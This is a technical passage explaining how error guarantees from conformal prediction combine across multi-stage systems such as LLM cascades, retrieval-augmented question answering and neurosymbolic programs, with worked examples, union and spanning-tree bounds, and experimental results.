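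Choosing a procedure separately for each input is even riskier. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei et al., 2025) gives an extreme example. On each input, one of ten procedures, picked at random, returns an empty set, and the other nine return every possible answer. Each procedure has 90% coverage, but a system that always uses the smallest set never covers the truth, because the smallest set is always the empty one.

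Coverage falls less when the developer chooses one model for all inputs. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, quote a bound on the loss of coverage when a developer calibrates several models on one dataset and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets. With eight candidates and 1,000 examples, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 85.3%. The loss is almost as large when the error budget is smaller, so a component allotted a 3.3% error rate could have an actual rate of up to 8%.

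Tuning on separate data avoids this loss but leaves fewer examples for setting the thresholds. In tests on forecasting vehicle positions, *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that methods that reserved data for tuning kept their average coverage at 95%, but their coverage varied more from one calibration set to the next. If data are too scarce to divide, a developer can instead calibrate each of K candidates at an error rate of α/K. By the union bound, all K sets then contain the truth with probability at least 1−α, so the developer can pick any of them, even a different one for each input. Hegazy and colleagues reduce this correction by choosing among the sets at random, favouring small ones. Calibrating each candidate at α/2, whatever K is, allows a rule that never picks from the larger half of the sets.

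### A cascade in which errors add exactly

In some systems the failures cannot coincide, so the union bound is exact. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) study one such system, the LLM cascade, in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*. A cascade saves money by trying a cheap model first. Each model gives an answer and a confidence score. If the score reaches that stage's threshold, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise, it passes the question to the next, more expensive model. If no score reaches its stage's threshold, the cascade returns the answer with the highest score.

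For each question, at most one stage of the cascade accepts an answer, so the probability that the cascade accepts a wrong answer is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions. A stage's contribution is the fraction of all questions on which it accepts a wrong answer. If a stage accepts answers to 10 of 100 questions and two of those answers are wrong, it contributes 2%, even though 20% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

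Their method, CompCRC, uses three separate sets of data. The first serves to build candidate splits and thresholds, and the second to choose among them. The third is for certification: the developer runs the chosen cascade on n fresh questions for each stage and counts the m questions on which that stage accepts a wrong answer. Stage k passes if

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α_k.

The cascade is deployed only if every stage passes. Otherwise, a policy fixed in advance replaces it. A stage with α_k below 1/(n+1) cannot pass even if it makes no errors, so the same minimum calibration size applies as before.

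The proof considers the n certification questions together with one future question. By exchangeability, any of the n+1 is equally likely to be the future one, so the proof holds out each in turn and runs the check on the rest. As in conformal risk control, the extra 1 stands for the worst possible result on the held-out question, so if any of these checks passes, the fraction of wrong acceptances among all n+1 questions is at most α_k. The number of held-out questions for which the check passes and the stage accepts a wrong answer is therefore at most α_k(n+1), because it is zero if no check passes and otherwise can't exceed the total number of wrong acceptances. The probability that stage k passes and then accepts a wrong answer to the future question is thus at most α_k, and adding these bounds across the stages gives α.

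This bounds the probability that a stage passes and then errs, which is weaker than bounding the error rate of a stage that has passed. With 384 certification questions and a 5.5% share of the error budget, a stage that contributes 8% error would pass about 2% of the time. The guarantee allows this because such passes are rare, but when one occurs, the developer deploys a stage that exceeds its share. A PAC test would directly limit the probability of such a pass.

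Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three open-weight models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). The total budget was α = 0.45, so the guarantee allows the cascade to accept wrong answers on up to 45% of questions. The chosen split gave the smallest model 26.3%, the next 13.2% and the largest 5.5%, and all stages passed on all three benchmarks. The table compares this cascade with one that has a single pooled budget and with the middle model alone. Costs are relative to a simple routing method.

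| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted, CompCRC | Accuracy, CompCRC | Accuracy, pooled budget | Accuracy, middle model | Cost, CompCRC | Cost, middle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.3% | 1.11 | 1.07 |

The advantage over the pooled budget was two to six questions out of 300, too few to show a real difference. Compared with an equal split, the chosen split cut costs by 13% to 33% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3 percentage points.

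Separate budgets show which stage is at fault, but they can also reject a system that is within its total budget. With a budget of 25% on GSM8K, the three certification figures added up to only 18.2%, yet the cascade failed because the last stage accepted one wrong answer too many among its 384 questions. The cascade often failed this way under stricter budgets, and the smallest budgets it passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag. Larger certification sets would help, and they need not require more labels, because the proof allows all stages to share one set. Each stage could have used all 1,020 certification questions instead of about a third of them.

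The definition of the loss is a more serious limitation, because an answer from either fallback counts as zero loss even when it is wrong. A cascade that accepted nothing would therefore satisfy any budget. This hardly affected the reported results, since the cascade fell back on only 3 of the 300 GSM8K questions and on none elsewhere. It would matter at strict budgets, where stages accept less and certification fails more often. The 45% budget is also very loose, since the middle model was wrong on at most 31% of questions on any benchmark. That model was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks.

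## Passing prediction sets from one component to the next

Error budgets add up only if each component stays within its share on the inputs it receives in the running system. Developers usually calibrate a component on correct inputs, such as questions paired with passages that an annotator marked as relevant, but in the running system it receives whatever the previous component outputs, right or wrong.

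A component calibrated on correct inputs can lose much of its coverage when its inputs are another component's estimates. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, tested a system that predicts how much two photographs of an indoor scene overlap. An upstream component estimates a depth map for each photograph, and a downstream component predicts the overlap from the two maps. Gong and colleagues calibrated the downstream component for 90% coverage on correct depth maps. On estimated maps, its intervals contained the true overlap only 27.5% of the time, even with importance weights to correct for the change in inputs.

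Such weights correct for unfamiliar inputs but not for incorrect ones. If the depth map is wrong, even a perfect downstream component would predict the overlap implied by that map, which may differ from the correct overlap for the photographs.

### Running the next component on every candidate

One remedy is to have the upstream component output a prediction set, run the downstream component on every member, and return the union of the results. Suppose the upstream set misses the true intermediate value with probability at most α₁, and the downstream component, run on the true intermediate value, misses the true answer with probability at most α₂. If neither misses, the union contains the true answer, because one of the downstream runs used the true intermediate value. By the union bound, the final set misses the true answer with probability at most α₁ + α₂.

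The downstream component no longer has to be reliable on wrong inputs, because the proof uses only its run on the true intermediate value, and the component was calibrated on true values. Runs on wrong candidates can add wrong answers to the union but can't remove the right one.

A University of Pennsylvania lecture gives the example of asking when the Chicago Cubs last won baseball's World Series before 2016. One retrieved passage mentions the team's first appearance since the 1945 World Series, and a language model that reads only this passage answers 1945 each time. A second passage mentions championships in 1907 and 1908, and a third mentions improvements in 2014. The union of the answers from the three passages is 1907, 1908, 1945 and 2014, which includes the correct answer, 1908.

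### Retrieval and a language model

TRAQ, the question-answering method of Li and colleagues, makes this procedure precise.

1. The retriever represents the question and each passage as vectors and scores each passage by its inner product with the question. The retriever's set contains every passage that scores above a threshold, which comes from the scores of annotated passages in the calibration set.
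2. For each passage in the set, the language model writes 30 answers. TRAQ groups answers that mean the same thing and treats each group's share of the 30 as its confidence, so 12 matching answers give a confidence of 0.4.
3. The groups above a second calibrated threshold form the language model's set for that passage.
4. The final set is the union over passages, with duplicates merged.

Let p* be the annotated passage and r* the right answer. Write R for the retriever's set, L(p) for the language model's set given passage p, and C for the final set. Then

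Pr(r* ∉ C) ≤ Pr(p* ∉ R) + Pr(p* ∈ R and r* ∉ C) ≤ α_R + Pr(r* ∉ L(p*)) ≤ α_R + α_L.

The middle step holds because C includes all of L(p*) whenever p* is in R. The same argument gives a PAC version.

Li and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to find the split of the budget that gives the smallest sets. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next split to try. In each round, the search proposes a split, sets both thresholds on 300 examples, measures the average size of the final sets, and updates the model. Li and colleagues then set the final thresholds on another 300 examples and test on 400 more.

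Li and colleagues tested TRAQ with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 7B, both long superseded, on three general datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD) and a biomedical one (BioASQ). They report that the search reduced the average set size by 16.2% at coverage targets of 80% and 90%. The reduction calculated from the set sizes they list is slightly smaller, about 14% (11% for marginal guarantees and 18% for PAC guarantees). At a 90% target, the marginal version with GPT-3.5 returned an average of 6 to 13 distinct answers per question, depending on the dataset. With Llama-2 on TriviaQA, it returned an average of 118, which is too many to be useful.

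Measured coverage was usually above the target, because the language model sometimes found the right answer in a passage other than the annotated one. But Li and colleagues used a lenient test for a right answer, accepting any whose Rouge-1 score, a measure of words shared with the annotated answer, exceeded 0.3. For one question about the cast of a television series, the annotated answer is "Dylan and Cole Sprouse". "Cole Porter" would score 0.33 on the usual version of Rouge-1 and be accepted.

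The theorem also assumes that the retriever's top 20 passages include the annotated one and that at least one of the 30 sampled answers is right. Li and colleagues kept only questions that met both conditions, 1,000 per dataset, so their results do not show how TRAQ performs on the rest. On BioASQ, the top 20 passages included the relevant one 75.7% of the time. If coverage is 90% on those questions and unknown on the others, the guaranteed coverage over all questions is 68%, and it falls further if we also account for questions the language model can't answer.

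To relax these assumptions, Li and colleagues suggest retrieving more passages and adding "I do not know" to the set when a classifier predicts that the model can't answer. They calibrate the classifier so that a fraction 1 − α of unanswerable questions get this entry, and count those questions as covered. This entry is honest, but it doesn't give the user an answer. TRAQ also takes a lot of compute, because with about 15 passages in the retriever's set, the language model writes 450 answers to each question.

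### Passing sets through ordinary code

A system can run a component on each of 15 passages, but not on every number in an interval. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) solves this problem for programs that combine neural networks with ordinary code, such as a query over the objects detected in a photograph. It uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on descriptions of sets, such as "between 0 and 8", instead of single values. Each operation returns a description that includes every result it could produce from members of its input sets. If every network's prediction set contains the true value, the program's output set therefore contains the true output, so developers can calibrate each network separately.

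*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program counts the handwritten entries in a ledger that are greater than 5. The digit recogniser returns the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}, so the count is 2 or 3. If each digit's set omits the true digit at most 1% of the time, the output set, here {2, 3}, omits the true count at most 4% of the time.

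An exact calculation has to try every combination of candidate digits. This example has four combinations, but five digits with four candidates each would have 1,024. Replacing {0, 8} with the interval from 0 to 8 avoids this work but loses information. If the program instead counted how many digits were between 1 and 7, inclusive, the exact answer would still be 2 or 3, because neither 0 nor 8 qualifies. The interval calculation would return 2 to 4, because the interval also contains the digits 1 to 7.

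Intervals also grow as a program calculates with them. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a+c, b+d], and their difference is [a−d, b−c]. For positive numbers, the product is [ac, bd] and the quotient is [a/d, b/c]. In the invented example below, three components predict the length of a delivery trip, the van's speed and the hourly cost, each to within 10%.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Interval | Width as a share of the estimate |
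|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 km | 90 to 110 | 20% |
| Speed | 50 km/h | 45 to 55 | 20% |
| Time (distance ÷ speed) | 2 h | 1.64 to 2.44 | 40% |
| Cost per hour | $20 | 18 to 22 | 20% |
| Total cost (time × cost per hour) | $40 | 29.5 to 53.8 | 61% |

The arithmetic uses none of the error budget, but the resulting range has to cover the worst combination of a long trip, a slow van and a high hourly cost. After ten multiplications by factors each known to within 10%, the result can be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 times the estimate.

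Some of the growth is unnecessary, because interval arithmetic does not record which quantities are related. Suppose the van has travelled between 40 and 60 km of its 90 to 110 km trip. Subtraction gives a remaining distance of 30 to 70 km. Adding back the distance travelled should give the original trip length, but interval arithmetic gives 70 to 130 km. When the full program is available in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues reduce this imprecision by also applying conformal prediction at intermediate points.

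The guarantee covers the output the program would give if every network were right, but that output may not be what the user wanted. One program in Barnaby and colleagues' paper finds people holding baseball bats by looking for people next to bats. Even with perfect object detection, it would include someone standing beside a bat on the ground.

*Quasar* (2025) introduces a programming language for code that language models write to carry out tasks, and it passes prediction sets through the program when model calls are uncertain. For example, a call with the question "Does this have alcohol?" can return "yes", "no" or both. *Quasar* scales all the thresholds together with one parameter, calibrated on held-out data, instead of splitting an error budget. When a call returns both answers, the output set has to include the results of both branches of the program. This works for code that only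 computes something, but not when one branch sends an email, because an agent can't both send it and not send it.

### Using the rules in both directions

Information can also flow backwards through a program. If someone confirms that exactly two of the four ledger digits are below 4, the uncertain second digit must be 0, because the third and fourth are too large. Barnaby and colleagues use such deductions to shrink the prediction sets after a user answers a question.

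In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) do something similar without a user. Their method, COCOCO, is for models that recognise concepts, such as two handwritten digits, and then infer a label from them by a known rule, such as addition. It calibrates one prediction set for the concepts and another for the label, then uses the rule to remove candidates from both.

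Suppose the true digits are 7 and 5. The model's prediction sets are {1, 7} and {5, 6} for the digits and {11, 12, 13} for their sum. The possible digit pairs add up to 6, 7, 12 or 13. COCOCO removes 11 from the sum set because no pair adds up to it, and removes the two pairs that begin with 1 because their sums are not in the sum set. This leaves the pairs (7, 5) and (7, 6) and the sums 12 and 13.

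One pass is enough because every remaining candidate has a partner that also remains. A sum remains only if some pair in the original concept set produces it, and that pair remains because its sum was in the original label set. The same argument applies in reverse to each remaining pair.

If the rule is correct and both original sets contain the truth, the revision never removes it. With error rates of α for the label set and β for the concept set, both revised sets therefore contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α − β. A developer who only needs the label could instead return every sum that the concept set allows, with a guarantee of 1 − β. In the example, that set would contain four sums instead of two. COCOCO therefore gets smaller sets by allowing an extra α of error probability.

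When the rule is sometimes wrong, the coverage of the deduced labels can fall to (1 − β)δ, where δ is the probability that deduction finds the true label when the concept set contains the true concepts. With β = 5% and δ = 90%, the guarantee falls from 95% to 85.5%.

Calibrating the concept set also requires concept labels, which developers seldom have. Bortolotti and colleagues reduce this need by calibrating each concept separately, so that no example needs labels for every concept. The concepts' error rates then add up to β, so each rate is very small when there are many concepts. Concept labels are still worth having, because these models can learn to predict the right final label from the wrong concepts. Calibrating on true concept labels would reveal this by producing very large concept sets.

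### Calibrating without end-to-end data

Gong and colleagues address systems whose developers have data for each component but none for the whole system. For the depth-map system, this means one dataset of photographs with true depth maps and another of true depth maps with true overlaps, with no scenes in common. They split the system's error into two parts:

- U is the change in the predicted overlap when the estimated depth maps replace the true ones. Computing it requires photographs and true depth maps, but no true overlaps.
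- W is the downstream component's error when it receives true depth maps.

By the triangle inequality, the system's error is at most U + W. A threshold for U plus a threshold for W therefore bounds the system's error, and the two thresholds' error rates add as usual. Gong and colleagues split the total error rate between the thresholds to get the narrowest interval. Because they choose the split using the same data that set the thresholds, the formal guarantee is slightly weaker than the target.

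Another version divides the data into clusters of similar depth maps and sets thresholds within each cluster. The table gives results for a 90% target on the indoor scenes and on a simulated system. The "Adaptive" method adjusts the error level as data arrive.

| Calibration | Coverage, indoor scenes | Interval width | Coverage, simulation | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream component only, importance weights | 27.5% | 0.33 | 74.6% | 0.78 |
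| Downstream component only, adaptive | 19.6% | 0.30 | 71.1% | 0.74 |
| Both components, no clusters | 99.6% | 1.50 | 99.7% | 2.01 |
| Both components, clusters | 90.8% | 1.22 | 94.5% | 1.37 |
| End-to-end data | 90.9% | 1.14 | 89.8% | 1.10 |

The clustered version comes close to calibration with end-to-end data, but its clusters held only about ten examples each. Splitting a 10% budget equally requires at least 19 examples per component for a finite threshold, so the 90.8% coverage is an experimental result, not a guarantee. Gong and colleagues also found that too many clusters pushed coverage below the target. None of the valid intervals is very informative, because even end-to-end calibration gives an average width of 1.14 for an overlap ratio that must lie between 0 and 1.

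The method assumes that each component's dataset matches the data in the running system, instead of requiring end-to-end data. The true depth maps in the downstream dataset must be distributed like those of the scenes that the system will photograph. If one team collected its data in offices and another in homes, the bounds on U and W apply to different kinds of building, and their sum may not hold for either kind. The two datasets alone can't fully test this assumption, because they have only the depth maps in common.

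### Attributing the interval's width to stages

A developer whose system produces wide intervals will want to know which component to improve. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, split the system's error in a way that is meant to answer this. In one of their examples, an upstream model predicts demand for new cars from semiconductor prices, and a downstream model predicts used-car prices from that demand. Let R be the system's error and R₂ the downstream model's error when it receives the true demand. The upstream contribution is

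ΔR₁ = |R − R₂|.

Since R ≤ ΔR₁ + R₂, the interval can again use the sum of two thresholds. If the thresholds have error rates c and d, coverage is at least 1 − c − d.

Suppose a used car's true price is $20,000. The downstream model predicts $19,000 from the true demand and $23,000 from the estimated demand. Then R₂ is $1,000, R is $3,000 and ΔR₁ is $2,000, so the bound equals the actual error. Gong and colleagues' U is $4,000, which gives a bound of $5,000. But computing ΔR₁ requires the true demand and the true price for the same example. A developer with such data could calibrate R directly, so the decomposition is useful mainly for diagnosis.

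The diagnosis can be misleading. If the prediction from the estimated demand were $21,000, R and R₂ would both be $1,000, and ΔR₁ would be zero, even though the upstream error moved the prediction by $2,000.

Adding the thresholds also tends to make the interval too wide, so Zhang and colleagues multiply them by weights a and b between 0 and 1. They test many pairs of weights on separate data and keep those that meet the coverage target, correcting for the number of tests. If no pair passes, the method returns no interval, a sign that the system may need retraining.

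Zhang and colleagues interpret the weights as showing how much each stage contributes, but coverage alone can't determine them. Suppose the thresholds are 2 for the upstream stage and 3 for the downstream stage, and the system needs an interval of ±3. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 give this interval with none of its width attributed to the upstream stage, while a = 1 and b = 1/3 give the same interval with two-thirds of its width attributed to that stage. The unweighted thresholds are a better guide, especially when a developer tracks them over time. A rise in ΔR₁ alone suggests that the upstream model has started receiving unfamiliar inputs.

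### Combining component tests with simulation

Manufacturers often test parts separately because assembling and testing the whole product is expensive. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2023) bounds the failure rate of such a product using measurements of each real component and a simulation of the whole. The simulation may be inaccurate, and its inputs may differ from those in real use.

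The method tracks how far the real system's signals could differ from the simulated ones, using a measure of distance between probability distributions. It starts with a bound on the distance between real and simulated inputs. For each component, it considers every weighting of the measured inputs that is consistent with the current bound, and finds the one whose real outputs differ most from the simulated outputs. That distance becomes the bound for the next component. At the end, the method reports the highest failure rate among all distributions of final outputs within the last bound.

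The result is a true upper bound only if the measured inputs cover all the inputs that each component will receive in the real system. This is hard to ensure because nobody has observed the real system in operation. If a component's behaviour is partly random, the developer also needs to know the distribution of its outputs at each measured input. With a limited number of measurements, the result is only an estimate of the bound.

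Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmark systems, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Only two of the 160 bounds they computed fell below the true rate. A simpler method treats the simulation as the real system and computes a 95% binomial bound. When the simulation's inputs were biased, that bound fell below the true rate in 67.5% of runs.

Making the bounds this reliable also makes them loose. For the five systems with several components, the average bounds ranged from 9% to 36% when the simulation and its inputs were accurate, and from 14% to 90% when neither was. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are too high for most safety-relevant uses, and suggest using the method as a check before expensive real-world testing.

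Even a few tests of the assembled system would usually give a better bound. If 29 independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. That bound is tighter than 18 of the 20 average bounds for systems with several components. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 29 runs about three-quarters of the time.

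## Measuring how far components fail together

The union bound doesn't account for components failing on the same input, so a developer who can prove how often this happens can claim a tighter guarantee. For two components, the correction is to subtract the rate at which both fail. For three or more, the obvious correction is wrong, and the valid one still needs a lot of labelled data.

### Two components

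If the two components of a chain have error rates p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability q, the chain fails with probability p₁ + p₂ − q, because adding p₁ and p₂ counts every joint failure twice.

Researchers often report a correlation instead of an overlap. Let Z₁ be 1 when component 1 fails and 0 otherwise, and define Z₂ in the same way for component 2. The average of Z₁Z₂ is q, so the correlation between the failures is

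ρ = (q − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)),

which rearranges to

q = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose each component fails on 5% of inputs and the correlation is 0.3. The term p₁p₂ is 0.25%, the overlap that independent components would have. The other term adds 0.3 × 4.75%, or 1.425%, which brings the overlap to 1.675%. The chain therefore fails on 8.325% of inputs, compared with the union bound of 10%.

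The overlap between two components' failures can be large even when their correlation is low. If one component fails on 5% of inputs and another on 1%, and the second fails only when the first does, the overlap is as large as it can be, but the correlation is only 0.44. Li recommends bounding the overlap itself, which also has exact confidence limits based on the binomial distribution. Some earlier work did not measure the overlap. For example, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, treated the monitored assumptions as conditionally independent.

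### Why subtracting every overlap fails

Li shows that for three or more components, adding the error rates and subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower bound on the chain's error rate, so the result can't serve as a guarantee.

If N components fail on the same input, the sum of error rates counts that input N times, and the sum of overlaps counts it once for each pair of failed components, or N(N−1)/2 times.

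| Components that fail | Pairs that fail | Failures minus pairs | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 1 |

The chain fails once in every row, but the formula gives zero when three components fail together and a negative number when four do. If three components always fail on the same 5% of inputs, the formula gives 15% − 15% = 0%, although the chain fails 5% of the time.

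The error grows with the length of the chain. If a developer splits a 10% budget equally and every pair of components has a correlation of 0.298, the average in Li's experiments, the formula reaches zero at eight components.

### The spanning-tree bound

A valid correction subtracts only some of the overlaps. Draw each component as a dot, and join the dots with lines so that every dot is connected to every other and there are no loops. This is a spanning tree, and for K components it has K − 1 lines. For any spanning tree,

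Pr(chain fails) ≤ p₁ + … + p_K − (the sum of the overlaps along the tree's lines).

*Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) credits this bound to Hunter (1976) and Worsley (1982).

The proof uses the same count as before. If N components fail on an input, with N at least 1, the tree has at most N − 1 lines between them, because its lines can't form a loop. The number of failures minus the number of these lines is therefore at least 1, so it counts the chain's failure at least once. If no component fails, both numbers are zero. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

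For example, suppose a chain has a retriever that fails on 6% of inputs, a reader that fails on 5%, and a formatter that fails on 4%. The overlaps are 2% for retriever and reader, 1.5% for reader and formatter, and 1% for retriever and formatter. The union bound is 15%. The best tree leaves out the smallest overlap and gives 15% − 3.5% = 11.5%. Subtracting all three overlaps would give 10.5%.

The true error rate is 10.5% plus the probability that all three components fail together. This probability can be anything from zero to 1%, the smallest pairwise overlap, so the true rate lies between 10.5% and 11.5%. For three components, no method that uses only error rates and pairwise overlaps can improve on the best tree, except by capping the bound at 100%.

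For longer chains, Kruskal's algorithm finds the best tree by going through the overlaps from largest to smallest and keeping each one that does not close a loop. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) applies the bound to collision risk along a robot's path and also gives a simpler version that joins each step to the next. For 40 components, the simpler version needs 39 overlaps instead of all 780.

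In practice, a developer has only lower confidence limits on the overlaps. These are enough because subtracting too little keeps the bound valid. If all the limits hold at once, the developer can choose the tree after seeing the data.

The tree bound is not always the best possible for more than three components. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, prove that it is the best possible when every pair of components is independent. But in that case the union bound is at most a third higher, and usually much closer. For three components with a 3.33% share each, knowing that every pair is independent lowers the bound only from 10% to 9.78%. The tree bound improves usefully on the union bound only when components fail together much more often than they would by chance.

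### What pairwise overlaps can't determine

Li constructed two three-component chains with the same error rates and pairwise correlations, which show how much pairwise data can leave undetermined. For each chain, the table shows how many components fail on each of 100 inputs, with failures spread evenly over the components.

| Components that fail | Inputs, chain A | Inputs, chain B |
|---|---|---|
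| 0 | 27 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 69 |
| 2 | 69 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 27 |

In both chains, each component fails on 50 inputs and each pair fails together on 27, but chain A fails on 73 inputs and chain B on 96. The tree bound is 150 − 54 = 96, which chain B reaches. Subtracting all three pairwise overlaps gives 69, which is too low for both chains.

A developer could not tell these chains apart from pairwise data, however much they collected, and would have to observe all three components on the same inputs. The components here are far less reliable than any a developer would deploy. With low error rates the range is narrower, as in the retriever example.

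The gap also appears in real data. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), but a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that all would be wrong on only 2.3%. A simpler version of this prediction was exact for two language models and about 2.5 times too low for all 67.

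Chen attributes the gap to a small group of problems that every model gets wrong. If 5% of problems are of this kind and each model independently gets 10% of the others wrong, two models are both wrong on 5.95% of problems, and ten are all wrong on just over 5%. Adding more models cannot bring a redundant system's error rate below 5%.

The format of the questions also mattered. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, there were none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options, there were 10. Guessing probably accounts for much of the difference, since with 50 or more models, at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck.

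Some of the joint failures in mathematics may be grading errors. Chen's automatic grader compared final answers, and the best model scored only 83.6%. If the grader rejects a correct answer because of how it is written, or the reference answer is wrong, many models will appear to fail together.

### The cost of proving overlap

Only joint failures are evidence of overlap, and they are rare when the components are good. If a developer checks n independent examples and finds no joint failure, the exact lower confidence limit on the overlap is zero. With at least one joint failure, it is positive. The probability of seeing at least one is 1 − (1−q)ⁿ, so detecting an overlap q with probability 1 − β requires

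n ≥ log β / log(1−q), or about log(1/β)/q.

For the overlap of 1.675% and β = 5%, the exact formula gives 178 examples. If the two components failed independently at 5% each, the overlap would be 0.25%, and detecting it would take about 1,200 examples. A better statistical method wouldn't help much, because Li proves that any method whose lower limits are valid with 95% confidence needs at least 137 examples for the 1.675% overlap.

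Detecting an overlap shows little about its size. After one joint failure in 178 examples, we can be 95% confident only that the overlap is at least 0.03%. With 3,500 examples and the expected 59 joint failures, that lower limit rises to about 1.3%, compared with a true value of about 1.7%. Each example needs a correct label for both components, and none may come from the data used to set the thresholds.

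A developer can use proven overlap to justify larger error shares. Raising a component's share lowers its threshold, which removes candidates from its prediction sets. Any input the component missed before is still a miss, so the overlap cannot shrink. With a proven overlap of 1.3%, two shares of 5% could each rise to 5.65%, and the bound on the chain would still be 10%. This works only if the scores stay the same.

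A developer who can observe both components together can simply count the inputs on which the chain fails. This gives one upper confidence limit on the chain's failure rate, instead of two upper limits on error rates and a lower limit on overlap, each with its own margin for chance. In the example, where the true failure rate is 8.325%, testing roughly 3,200 inputs would give a 95% chance that the upper limit falls below 10%.

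### Li's intrusion-detection experiment

Li tested these ideas on the two-stage pipeline for detecting network attacks. Stage 1 puts each record of traffic into one of five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server so that it stops responding. Stage 2 identifies the attack as one of four variants. Li used six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two datasets, one of denial-of-service attacks and one of probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses. Li split a 10% budget equally, giving each stage 5%.

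The correlation between the stages' misses depended strongly on the dataset. For denial-of-service attacks, it ranged from −0.042 to 0.049 across the six models and averaged 0.013. For probes, it ranged from 0.145 to 0.780 and averaged 0.583. Li's abstract gives the range as 0 to 0.78, which is the range across individual models with the small negative values rounded to zero. The introduction gives it as about 0 to 0.58, using the averages for the two datasets.

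Li first audited 397 denial-of-service examples and 109 probes. Direct counts of chain failures gave an average upper limit of 12.4%, worse than the union bound of 10% that was available without any audit. The number of examples needed to detect an overlap ranged from 102 to 2,966, depending on the model and dataset, so the audit was often too small. Li then enlarged it to 3,500 denial-of-service examples and 1,376 probes, with these average results:

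| Quantity | Chain's error rate |
|---|---|
| Measured rate | 7.3% |
| Union bound from the error budget | 10% |
| Upper limit from counting chain failures directly | 8.6% |
| Sum of separate upper limits for the two stages | 10.6% |
| The same sum minus the proven overlap | 9.9% |

Counting chain failures directly lowered the bound by 13.7%, from 10% to about 8.6%. The modular method, which combines separate limits for the stages and their overlap, lowered it by only 0.6%. It proved an average overlap of 0.69 percentage points, but the sampling margins on the two stages' error rates cancelled nearly all of this gain.

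Even the 13.7% gain comes only partly from dependence. The stage error rates Li lists add up to only about 8.4% on average, because the stages for probes missed less often than their budget allowed. Of the 2.7 points between the budget and the measured rate, about 1.6 come from these low error rates and 1.1 from overlap. The direct count captures both effects. All six models stayed below the 10% bound on probes, but only one did on denial-of-service attacks, where the stages missed as often as their budgets allowed and rarely failed together.

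Li also put the estimated correlation into the formula for two components, which gave an average of 8.6% as well. This result is only an estimate, and the measured error rate was higher in two of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### Correlation created by labels

In an earlier version of the experiment, the average correlation was 0.78 and the improvement over the union bound was 37%. Li later discovered that the labels had caused most of this. Stage 2 was supposed to name the attack technique, but in all 20,958 audited examples, each traffic category had exactly one technique, so the technique label only repeated the category label.

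The same thing can happen whenever one label determines another. Suppose stage 1 identifies an animal as a bird or a mammal, and stage 2 identifies its species. Suppose also that the class set includes the class of every species in the species set, such as "bird" for "robin". If the class set misses the true class, the species set must also miss the true species, so the overlap equals stage 1's error rate. With error rates of 4% for stage 1 and 5% for stage 2, the correlation is 0.89, whatever models the developer uses.

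The subtraction is still correct in this case, and the chain's error rate is 5%. But stage 1 needs no share of the error budget, because its failures add nothing to those of stage 2. The correlation also gives no information about another system whose stages answer separate questions.

### Shared difficulty or shared models

Two stages that run on the same model might fail together because the model has particular weaknesses, or because some inputs are hard for any model. Li tested this by comparing three pairings: both stages on the same model, each stage on a different model, and both stages on the same model but with the examples shuffled so that the stages saw different inputs.

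| Dataset | Same model | Different models | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attacks | 0.013 | 0.028 | −0.004 |
| Probes | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.006 |

For probes, using a different model for stage 2 left the correlation almost unchanged, but shuffling the examples removed it. This suggests that the stages fail together on inputs that are hard for all six models.

The evidence does not fully support Li's conclusion that sharing a model has no material effect. For probes, the rate at which the stages failed together was 1.8 percentage points higher than independence would predict. Using the same model could account for up to 0.53 points of this excess, or about 30%, based on the 95% confidence interval. For denial-of-service attacks, the total excess was only 0.06 points, too small for the test to separate the effect of sharing a model from other causes. The six models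 also learned each stage's task from the same training examples, so the test can't separate failures on hard inputs from mistakes that those examples taught every model.

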